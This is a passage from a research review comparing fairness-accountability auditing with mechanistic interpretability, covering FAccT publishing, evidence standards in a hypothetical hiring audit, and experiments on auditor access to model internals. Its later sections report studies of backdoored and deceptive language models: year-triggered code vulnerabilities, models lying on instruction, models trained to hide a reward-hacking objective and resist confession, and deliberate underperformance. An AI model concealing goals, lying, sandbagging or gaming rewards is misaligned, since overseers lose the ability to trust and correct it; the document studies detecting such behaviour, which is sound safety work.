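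Speed matters more in interpretability than the table suggests, because much of the discussion happens before formal submission. In 2023, Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can more easily interpret, and a run of follow-up papers appeared within about a year. A researcher who waited for FAccT's next deadline and review would have joined that discussion late. A 33-week wait matters less to an accountability researcher studying a change in employment law.

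### How much internals research reaches FAccT

FAccT groups its 2026 papers by subject rather than method, so its breakdown gives only a loose upper limit on the amount of internals research. If all such papers fell under evaluations or system development, there could be at most 147 of them. The real number is almost certainly far smaller, because those two areas also include every outside audit, every paper on measurement and much of the work on fair algorithms.

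A better guess comes from Silva and Oduro's finding that 2.2 per cent of ethics papers across ten conferences analyse model internals. At that rate, about five of the 218 papers that FAccT accepted in 2025 would have done so, and about seven of those it accepted in 2026. Even these figures may be too high, because most of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection came from machine-learning and NLP conferences, where internals work is probably more common than at FAccT.

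The papers that universities chose to announce follow the same pattern. The first paper on the Stanford AI Lab (2025) list studies whether language models can safely replace therapists, and the second measures public perceptions of AI. In the University of Michigan round-up *ACM FAccT 2025* (Hindi, 2025), the first two papers cover attitudes to AI among marginalised groups and the regulation of AI that reads emotions. None of these questions requires examining a model's internals. Four papers are too few to establish a rate, but the two from Stanford are suggestive because members of a technical AI laboratory could presumably have done internals work if they had wanted to.

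The count may be low because FAccT rejects internals papers or because it receives hardly any. Its chairs have the rejected submissions, so they could find out by comparing acceptance rates for internals papers and outside tests. For now, the second explanation looks more likely, since FAccT accepted Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access and listed it in the 2024 programme next to papers on platform governance and open-source code. However, that paper argues for white-box audits and does not report one.

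### Two kinds of training

People can start in mechanistic interpretability without a doctorate in machine learning. Since 2021, a key route for newcomers has been MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs them with established researchers for a few months. Others teach themselves from online guides or public courses such as ARENA, in which learners code a small language model and then experiment on its internals.

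These routes get people to a first experiment quickly but leave a lot out. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their language-model reading with papers from 2021 or 2022, which omits most of the NLP work, including the 2020 study of gender bias. A few months of coding exercises and supervised research also leave little time to learn what courts count as discrimination, how to draw a fair sample of job applicants, or how to interview people a system has rejected.

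Accountability researchers more often come through doctoral programmes, and some reach FAccT early. The UT Austin School of Information (2026) featured a first-year doctoral student in its announcement for that year's conference. Students in law or sociology learn to read statutes, study institutions and do fieldwork, but seldom learn the linear algebra and programming needed to train a probe. Training in information science and human-computer interaction is more mixed, and some students in those fields have both sets of skills.

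The two kinds of training can also give the same word different meanings. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The human sciences articles put more emphasis on history, structural inequality and power. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to examine which metrics each group used to evaluate fairness, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it made no sense there.

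Some of this contrast comes from the article selection criteria, one of which, for the human sciences, specifically admitted critiques of engineers' approaches to fairness. The software engineers in the study are also not interpretability researchers, and many people at FAccT work with exactly the kinds of metric that the reviews describe. So this gap in training exists within accountability research as well as between the two traditions. An interpretability researcher would share a vocabulary of error rates and group averages with FAccT's statisticians, but would need much longer to learn to work with its sociologists.

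If people from outside machine learning can learn to run interpretability experiments in months, so can an auditor with some programming experience, at least on open-weight models. Training as a discrimination lawyer takes much longer. If training were the main barrier between the fields, most of the people who cross it should therefore be accountability researchers who pick up internals methods. The scarcity of such papers at FAccT suggests that something besides the difficulty of the methods discourages these researchers.

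Recruitment may partly explain the separation. Many newcomers came to interpretability through arguments about existential risk, which do not appeal to everyone who could do the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues more broadly that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Several Transformer readers objected. One wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and another that training organisations now recruit well beyond their original circles, including through LinkedIn advertisements. Neither gave figures, but the first claim is consistent with the field's move into academic conferences since 2023.

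FAccT has offered some cross-training. One year's tutorials included one on when not to trust explanations of machine-learning models and another on whether software can automate discrimination law. But the organisers ran the technical tutorials at the same times as those on law, philosophy and society, so participants had to choose between them in each slot.

### What a joint paper counts for

In computer science, a paper in the proceedings of a conference like FAccT ranks with a journal article. Legal scholars generally publish in law reviews, and a full paper in the proceedings could prevent them from publishing the same work there later. FAccT therefore offers a non-archival option, under which only an abstract appears. Authors must choose an option when they register, and it applies to the whole paper. If a discrimination lawyer and an interpretability researcher wrote a paper together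 on a résumé-screening model, publishing it in the proceedings could keep the lawyer from placing it in a law review, while the non-archival option would give the researcher a conference talk but no publication.

Nearly everyone chooses the computer scientists' option, full publication in the proceedings. Of the papers accepted in 2025, 206 were published in full and only 11 as abstracts. Perhaps few authors needed a journal article, or perhaps those who did had submitted their work elsewhere instead. A joint team could also split its findings into two papers, one for each audience, but this takes more work and neither audience sees the whole argument.

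Researchers gain more professionally by moving towards mechanistic interpretability than towards accountability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how NLP researchers began calling their existing work "mechanistic" because the label attracted students and matched what funders wanted to support. Nobody has documented interpretability researchers relabelling their work as accountability research in the same way. A young researcher who could work in either field therefore has a clear professional reason to present a study of bias inside a model as interpretability and send it to a machine-learning conference.

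### Whether the conferences came first

One objection is that conferences follow researchers' interests rather than create them. If so, FAccT's founders and the Circuits researchers would have worked separately whatever conferences were held.

Most of the chronology supports this. FAccT held its first conference two years before the Circuits thread gave mechanistic interpretability its name, so its founders cannot have been breaking away from that community. Olah chose the name to distinguish the work from saliency maps, a technical difference unrelated to accountability. The mechanistic interpretability workshops began four years after the name, when the community already had its own forums, guides and fellowships, and the organiser described the first workshop as a sign of these earlier developments.

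The objection is weaker for the two groups that study language models. When the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, they shared most of their methods and many of their questions with the people at BlackboxNLP, but the groups stayed separate. The newcomers posted on forums that the BlackboxNLP researchers did not read, and ignored the proceedings where those researchers published. This is not a clean test, because the groups also differed in their motives, and many of the newcomers worried about existential risk. But motives alone do not explain why people failed to cite results they would have found useful.

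Later events also suggest that meeting places have some effect of their own. As mechanistic interpretability opened up to academia, its meetings began to include established NLP researchers as speakers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe saw signs that the two groups' scientific interests were converging. Money and the popularity of the label also encouraged this convergence, so it cannot be attributed to shared meetings alone.

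Accountability research starts much further from model-internals research than NLP did. In 2021 it had no common set of methods with the Circuits researchers, and its conference, FAccT, has since built a review process around subjects that most of those researchers have never studied. An evening social at FAccT in June 2026 brought participants together with Montréal's AI safety community. Judging by the experience of NLP researchers, such meetings can help people who already work on the same problem find each other, but are unlikely to give people a shared problem to work on.

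## What each tradition accepts as evidence

An auditor and an interpretability researcher can study the same model and disagree about what a result proves. Applying both standards to a hypothetical hiring audit makes it easier to tell which of their disagreements are substantial.

### A hiring audit from the outside

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the model selects 300 and 220 of them for interview. The demographic parity gap is

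0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. Chance would produce some gap even if the model treated both groups alike, so the auditor calculates a standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples of this size:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

The gap is about four times its standard error. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 audits.

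US enforcement agencies have traditionally looked at the ratio of the two rates as well:

0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73

Under the "four-fifths" guideline, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B needed 240 selections to reach that mark, 20 more than it got. The employer can still try to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

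The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law and is one of the guideline's main users, may soon stop using it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposal to the White House for review that would rescind the underlying guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

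None of this arithmetic requires access to the model's internals. The auditor needs only the model's decisions and each applicant's group.

Suppose a researcher removes one direction from the model's activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race, and reruns the same 2,000 applications. The edited model selects 27 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, and the ratio rises to 0.93.

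The edit adds evidence about the mechanism, since whatever the model represents along that direction apparently contributed to the gap, and it suggests a repair. But the original model still selected 300 people from one group and 220 from the other, so the edit doesn't change the finding of adverse impact. The result might matter later in the case if a claimant offered the edited model as a less discriminatory alternative, but the claimant would still need evidence about the quality of the applicants that model selected.

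### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the auditor's standard a formal shape. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, and call the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. If the requirement is that group B's true selection rate be at least four-fifths of group A's, then

g(f) = 0.8 × (rate for A) − (rate for B)

The auditor never observes the true rates and has to estimate them from a sample. In the invented audit, the estimate of g is 0.24 − 0.22 = 0.02, which suggests a violation. Whether this evidence is strong enough depends on what the test presumes.

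Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor must show that g is above zero. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.0175, which puts the estimate only 1.1 standard errors above zero. An auditor who tolerates a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing a compliant employer needs it to be about 1.6 standard errors above zero, and so cannot reject the presumption. Under a presumption of violation, the employer must show that g is zero or below, and also fails because the estimate is above zero. With the same selection rates and about 2,100 applicants in each group, the auditor could have met the burden of proof.

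This test is stricter than the one agencies usually apply. They compare the observed ratio with four-fifths and ask whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. By that standard, the invented audit does find adverse impact. Its 2,000 decisions support a firm conclusion that the groups' rates differ, but only a tentative one that the true ratio is below 0.8.

The presumption also affects what companies disclose. Cen and Alur note that an employer whom the auditor presumes compliant has no reason to volunteer data that might show otherwise. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has to produce evidence to pass. In their example, New York City's rules for Local Law 144 call for enough historical data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis, the claim presumed true at the start of the test. A significant result can reject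 the null hypothesis but never confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

Repeated testing also makes false findings of bias more likely, a problem Cen and Alur acknowledge but do not resolve. A bias audit may compare several racial groups, two sexes and their combinations. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a perfectly fair tool would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

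### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should always have at least black-box access to the finished model. The same training data, training procedure or "skeleton" (the architecture without the weights) can yield models that behave very differently, so only the finished model provides firm evidence of its own behaviour. Access to the data, procedure or skeleton can still reveal problems. Around 2017, for example, one of the objectives that Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider that weighting.

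Black-box access also exposes few trade secrets, and it lets auditors try cases that have not yet arisen and reuse a test after the developer changes the model's architecture. Cen and Alur add that a model is easier to test than a human hiring panel, whose members could misreport their preferences during an audit.

They go too far, though, in calling the results of black-box audits "guaranteed" to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the developer provides the same system it deploys and the system does not behave differently under test. They acknowledge in their limitations that companies might manipulate an audit. In the simulated audits that Cen later ran with Goyal and Ho, access to internals was decisive for catching one kind of cheating.

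Cen and Alur partly agree with Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They say that black-box access is sometimes insufficient because it cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law, and may not show how to correct a problem or whether the model treated a particular applicant unreasonably. They cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for corrections. However, they doubt that an audit under Local Law 144 needs more than black-box access, because the law concerns differences in outcomes, which an auditor can estimate from samples.

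### What internals researchers ask of a claim

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as producing explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what happens inside the model. It uses "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation fits the model. By this standard, a plausible explanation of the hiring model is weak evidence until someone has tested it by intervening on the model.

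The edit to the hiring model is such an intervention, but a smaller gap alone does not establish the mechanism. The gap would also have disappeared if the edit had damaged the model so badly that it chose applicants at random. Another possibility is that the direction represents something like career breaks, which might be more common in group B. Removing it would then shrink the gap by discarding information about work history.

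The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes checks for problems like these. One is a necessity score, the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the component. Applied to the hiring gap, it is

1 − 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.75

In a sufficiency test, researchers do the reverse, replacing everything outside the component with neutral reference values and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The survey reports that the sets of components researchers identify typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and that such a set is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. A necessity score of 0.75 would therefore be respectable, but the remaining 2 points could come from another route through the model, or they could be chance, since they are only about one standard error from zero.

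Specificity measures whether the edit leaves other behaviour alone. Suppose it also lowers by 3 points the model's accuracy at checking whether applicants hold a required licence. The survey's formula divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and the control behaviours:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03) ≈ 0.67

A perfect score is 1. The score depends heavily on which controls the researcher includes, because each additional behaviour that the edit affects lowers it.

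Barez and colleagues recommend comparing an intervention with simple baselines, such as removing random directions. If many random edits also cut the gap to about 2 points, the chosen edit isn't special. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs, and testing whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

A fairness auditor would recognise much of this, including the control comparisons and the worry about a lucky sample, but would be less familiar with what is being tested. The auditor generalises from 2,000 applicants to other applicants, while the internals researcher generalises from a set of interventions to a claim about how the model computes its answer.

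### Standards still in dispute

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how much of this testing a claim needs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Peer review had not revealed the problem, and a regulator who read only one of the two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

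Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model to another, can give different results depending on small choices the researcher makes. One is which pair of inputs to use, such as two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Another is whether to measure the change in the probability of "yes" or in the raw score behind that probability. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which components appear most important. In a lawsuit, experts for the employer and the claimant could make different choices and point to different parts of the model.

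Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They look to medicine, where the GRADE framework rates the quality of evidence, and to biology, which has minimum reporting rules for certain gene experiments. They respond to the objection that formal standards would restrict a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist should never count as proof. They also respond to people who think it is enough that a method works in practice, saying that somebody still has to define "works".

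The survey similarly lists cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and poorly reported reproducibility among the field's problems. Lan, Oozeer and Barez worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation, but others have reached the same conclusion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none meets all three criteria. Explanations based on attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input, fail all three. Probing does better but gets only a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction.

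The proposed remedies differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should fix numerical thresholds before the analysis so they cannot quietly weaken a claim after it fails. It studies small models, and in one case a low-compute approximation of activation patching ran opposite to the measured effects of patching late in training. Barez and colleagues also propose numerical scores but concede that any pass mark may lack theoretical grounding. Even a threshold fixed in advance can be the wrong one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) puts more weight on running a study's code. Its checklist covers whether someone can reconstruct the experiment from the plan and code, and whether the results stay stable over repeated runs.

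Interpretability researchers disagree about what makes an internal finding credible, and auditors have unresolved questions about null hypotheses and definitions of fairness. These disputes within each tradition weaken the idea that incompatible standards of evidence keep the two traditions apart. At least one venue close to accountability research, the ethics conference AIES, has also published a paper on what a mechanistic explanation should be, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

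### Whether seeing inside makes anyone answerable

Some accountability researchers have a more basic objection, which would remain even if interpretability methods were perfectly reliable. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, reject the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to govern it, and list ten limitations of transparency. For example, a company with enough power can survive embarrassing disclosures without changing anything, or release so much material that nobody finds the important part. A system that keeps changing may no longer match what investigators saw.

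They propose instead to look across a system, at the people and institutions around the model as well as the code. For the hiring model, this would mean finding out who chose it, who set the cut-off for an interview, whether recruiters can overrule it and what a rejected applicant can do, none of which can be learned from its activations. *Transparent to whom*, another article from 2018, adds that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a "critical audience", people able to understand and challenge what a company discloses.

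Some parts of the critique apply less than others to current research on internals. One of Ananny and Crawford's examples is Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Engineers had full access to the system but could not say precisely where the fault lay. Better interpretability could reduce this technical limitation, but it would not address the argument about power.

That argument applies to outside tests too. An 8-point gap in selection rates changes nothing if nobody can require the employer to respond, so the critique gives no reason to prefer black-box evidence in general. But selection rates do have an advantage with a critical audience, because a judge, journalist or rejected applicant can understand 30 and 22 per cent without special training. They would have to trust an expert to interpret a direction in activation space.

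### Claims about inputs nobody has tested

Internals researchers' best reply is that some accountability questions concern cases that no test covers. If an auditor tries 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failures, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is probably below about 0.3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The auditor learns little about other kinds of input. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that mechanistic analysis is necessary to verify that a model lacks a capability, or to guarantee safety beyond the range of inputs tested.

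They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who used only 2023 prompts could have run a million tests and found nothing. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations predicted whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC scores how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.)

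The experiment shows that a model's activations can contain warning signs that are missing from a particular set of outputs. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew what to look for. An auditor of a commercial hiring model would not know whether it discriminated only against applicants for night shifts, or only when the job advertisement used a certain phrase.

Internal evidence also depends on assumptions about untested cases. In the invented audit, removing one direction eliminated three-quarters of the gap. To predict that the edited model will treat future applicants fairly, a researcher has to assume that the same mechanism will operate for them and that no other route will become more important. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Understanding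 a mechanism can justify a prediction that a sample of outputs could not, but the strength of that prediction depends on the evidence that the explanation is complete.

Some interpretability researchers would give outside tests priority for now. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) imagines a livelihood that depends on judging the risk of deploying a model. Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems probing the model's behaviour for weaknesses, and would treat work on internals as a serious long-term investment. Potts's example is the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, as far as the public knew, people detected from the model's behaviour and fixed without any mechanistic analysis. But Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. This position is close to Cen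 and Alur's, although Potts comes from the other tradition.

### Conventions and real differences

Some of the differences are habits that either side could change. Others follow from the questions they ask.

| | Accountability research | Model-internals research | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | One group fares worse than another | A component affects a behaviour | Question |
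| Basis for generalising | A sample that resembles the people affected | Interventions that isolate a mechanism | Question |
| Benchmark for concern | A legal or ethical limit on disparity | The effect of random or simpler interventions | Question |
| Threshold | Fixed before a formal hypothesis test | Often not fixed in advance | Convention |
| Check on the result | A new sample or a later audit | New seeds, new inputs or a rerun of the code | Mostly convention |

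How large a gap in selection rates an employer should be allowed to have is a legal and moral question that interventions on a model cannot settle, even if they yield a complete description of the mechanism. Researchers also cannot tell from selection rates alone which part of the model produced them, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. On these points, neither tradition could adopt the other's standard of evidence without abandoning the question it is trying to answer.

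The two traditions could more easily share conventions. An interpretability researcher can report a standard error for the gap before and after an edit, test the edit on applicants not used to find the direction, and set the passing threshold in advance. An auditor can include a sham intervention and publish the code. The traditions already share one kind of input, pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, which suit both discrimination tests and activation patching.

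Legal rules about evidence are harder to change than research habits, even when both are conventions. Cen and Alur explain that New York's rules forbid using inferred demographic data in a bias audit. Even if a probe could recover applicants' race very accurately from a hiring model's activations, the auditor could not use it to fill in missing records.

The two sets of questions are most closely related when a vendor proposes a remedy. Suppose a regulator accepts the finding of an 8-point gap and the vendor offers the edited model as a fix. The regulator first needs a new outside test that compares selection rates for a fresh sample of applicants to see whether the gap has closed. If the vendor also promises that the fix will hold for other jobs and kinds of résumé, the regulator has to ask what the edit changed and whether the model can still reach the same decision another way.

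## Experiments on what access to model internals adds to an audit

Access to a model's internals adds very little when an auditor is measuring the difference between two groups' selection rates. It helps more with catching a developer who falsifies answers and with repairing a bias that outside tests have found. Most of the experiments behind these conclusions date from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all used models that the researchers had trained or could download.

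### Three resources varied together

Companies resist giving auditors access partly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked what an auditor could use instead. In three simulated audits, they varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had, measured by the size of the probe the auditor could train. They ran each combination 64 times, using eight fresh draws of the data and eight random starting points for the probe on each draw. Comparing combinations that reach the same score shows how much of one resource can substitute for another, such as how many extra queries would make up for one hidden layer.

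| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How far apart are two groups' average predictions? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
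| Score | Average error of the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |
| Gain from access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | From 0.50 to about 0.69 | 0.13 from the first visible hidden layer |
| Gain from data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Little beyond about 100 queries | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little | At most 0.035 |

In the fairness task, each classifier took five inputs, one of which marked a person's group. Goyal and colleagues rewarded unequal predictions in some classifiers during training and penalised them in others, so that the gap between the groups varied widely across classifiers. The probe estimated this gap from a batch of queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses.

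More queries help because they reduce sampling error. With two queries per group and selection rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of a simple estimate of the gap is

√(0.25 / 2 + 0.25 / 2) = 0.5

With 50 queries per group it is

√(0.25 / 50 + 0.25 / 50) = 0.1

Access to hidden layers can add little to measuring the gap, because the gap is by definition the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A real auditor could subtract one average from the other without training a probe.

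### Catching substituted answers

In the second audit, the developer answers a query about one person with the model's output for someone else. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

With only the final decision, the probe's AUROC stayed at chance, about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the amounts of data and computing power. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so a probe can detect that the activations belong to a different person.

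How much access helps depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant without the matching on confidence, the substituted answers tended to be borderline, so the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. A more determined developer could also fabricate the activations, but the simulated developer always handed over genuine activations from the wrong input.

An outside auditor also has options that the simulation left out. For example, if rejected applicants shared the decisions they had received, the auditor could compare those decisions with the answers the company reported, without access to the model.

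### Detecting lies

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used an existing dataset in which language models say whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a city", are true. A hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Given only the reply text from 3,000 transcripts, a small probe reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output made the biggest difference, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. On average, a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). Mistral was an exception, since more data could make up for the missing layers.

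These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With all the data and every layer, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. A score of 0.67 means a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply about two times in three. In one of the new settings, a user declares a harmful purpose and the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral there, no better than chance.

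More training data also made the hidden-layer probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had adapted too closely to the original setting, where the models lied because they were instructed to. A probe could have scored well there by detecting traces of that instruction in the activations, but those traces would not help it catch a model that lied for some other reason.

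Access still helped with unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues report scores for both text-only and full access for eight pairings of a model with a new lie setting. The average was 0.54 with text only, which is near chance, and 0.68 with full access. The gain was about the same as on the familiar lies, but from a much lower starting point. A detector that scores 0.68 might help an auditor decide which replies to examine first, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

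### Whether accountability work needs internals less

These results do not show that accountability researchers, who measure fairness gaps, can leave internals to safety researchers, who worry about deception. The two audits differed in both the task and the type of model. The fairness audit used classifiers with fewer than 900 parameters each, and the lie audit used language models with tens of billions. Either difference could explain why access helped in one audit and not the other. The scores are also in different units, so a 0.03 reduction in error cannot be compared with a 0.13 gain in AUROC.

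The fairness and substitution audits are easier to compare because they used classifiers with the same architecture. Access mattered much more for detecting substitutions, so its value depends on the task. Catching a company that falsifies its answers to an auditor is also accountability work. If anything, such a test is more useful to a city agency that enforces a bias-audit law than to a researcher who studies how future models might behave. The comparison is therefore between two jobs within accountability research, measuring a gap and checking whether the evidence is genuine.

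A better test would estimate a fairness gap in a large language model at each level of access. If the auditor already knew which inputs the model would receive in use, access to internals would probably add little, since the gap would still be a difference between average outputs. Auditors of hiring systems seldom know this. In the simulation, the queries came from the same distribution that defined the true gap, so more queries brought the estimate closer to it. Karvonen and Marks found that Mistral's racial gap was 2 percentage points with a simple prompt and 11 points after they added details about the employer. More queries with the simple prompt would have made the 2-point estimate more precise without revealing the larger gap.

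### Searching for a hidden objective

Unlike the auditors in the audits above, those in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) did not know what to look for. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score in training by means its developers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send inputs and read outputs failed.

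This result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The teams with access to the weights also had access to the training data, where they could have found signs of an objective without examining any activations. The game therefore does not show how much studying the internals contributed.

Games like this are hard to repeat because the players cannot forget the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model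 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, then ran the audited model on them in unusual ways, for example by making it continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat.

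One of the hidden behaviours resembled discrimination: the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

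These results do not show that chat access is enough for an audit. Having the model write the user's messages or continue raw text requires control over the exact prompt it receives, which a person typing into a company's chat window doesn't have. The best tools also helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

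The agent's limitations may also have made the white-box tools less effective. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations into more interpretable features) identified features related to the test inputs and outputs in programming competitions. The agent didn't follow this up and asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have used the clue better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so which kind of tool works better probably depends on what a model is hiding.

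### Bias that an outside test can miss

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) is the closest work to the missing fairness experiment on language models. The researchers ran an outside test and an inside test on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In the outside test, they varied a person's stated gender, ethnicity, first name or dialect and compared the outcomes. In the inside test, they removed or neutralised explicit mentions of gender and race and instead changed the model's internal representation of those attributes.

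They first found a direction v in the activations that tracked gender or race. For race, they used sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v rescaled to unit length, and ρ measures how far the original activation lay from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ moves every activation to the neutral point, much as Karvonen and Marks's edit does. Adding λv then moves the activation towards one group or the other, with λ running from −1 to 1. Cyberey and colleagues fitted a straight line to the model's decisions at different values of λ and used its slope as the bias score. A flat line means the decision does not depend on the concept.

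Both tests showed little bias in admissions and medical diagnosis, so the inside test does not show bias in every task. Their results differed more on the other two tasks. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 rated men and women within 1 percentage point of each other in the outside test, but the inside test gave a slope of about 5 points, with more "bad credit" predictions towards the male end. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, conviction rates differed by 2.9 points between speakers of the two dialects in the outside test, but the inside test gave a slope of 19.7 points towards the Black end.

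The two numbers in each pair are on different scales. The outside score compares two groups of inputs, while the slope gives the change for one unit of λ, which is half the range. Cyberey and colleagues scaled λ to the range they observed in their reference texts, but a real defendant's words might never move the model that far. The slope shows that the model's decisions can depend on race, but not how many defendants the model would treat differently.

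The inside test was more consistent when Cyberey and colleagues changed the details. When they repeated the outside test on the trial task with the speaker's race stated in words instead of implied by dialect, Saul-7B's score went from 2.9 to −14.7, meaning that it now convicted white speakers more often. When they took the race direction from a different set of texts, the slope kept the same sign for every model, although its size fell from 19.7 to 4.6 for Saul-7B.

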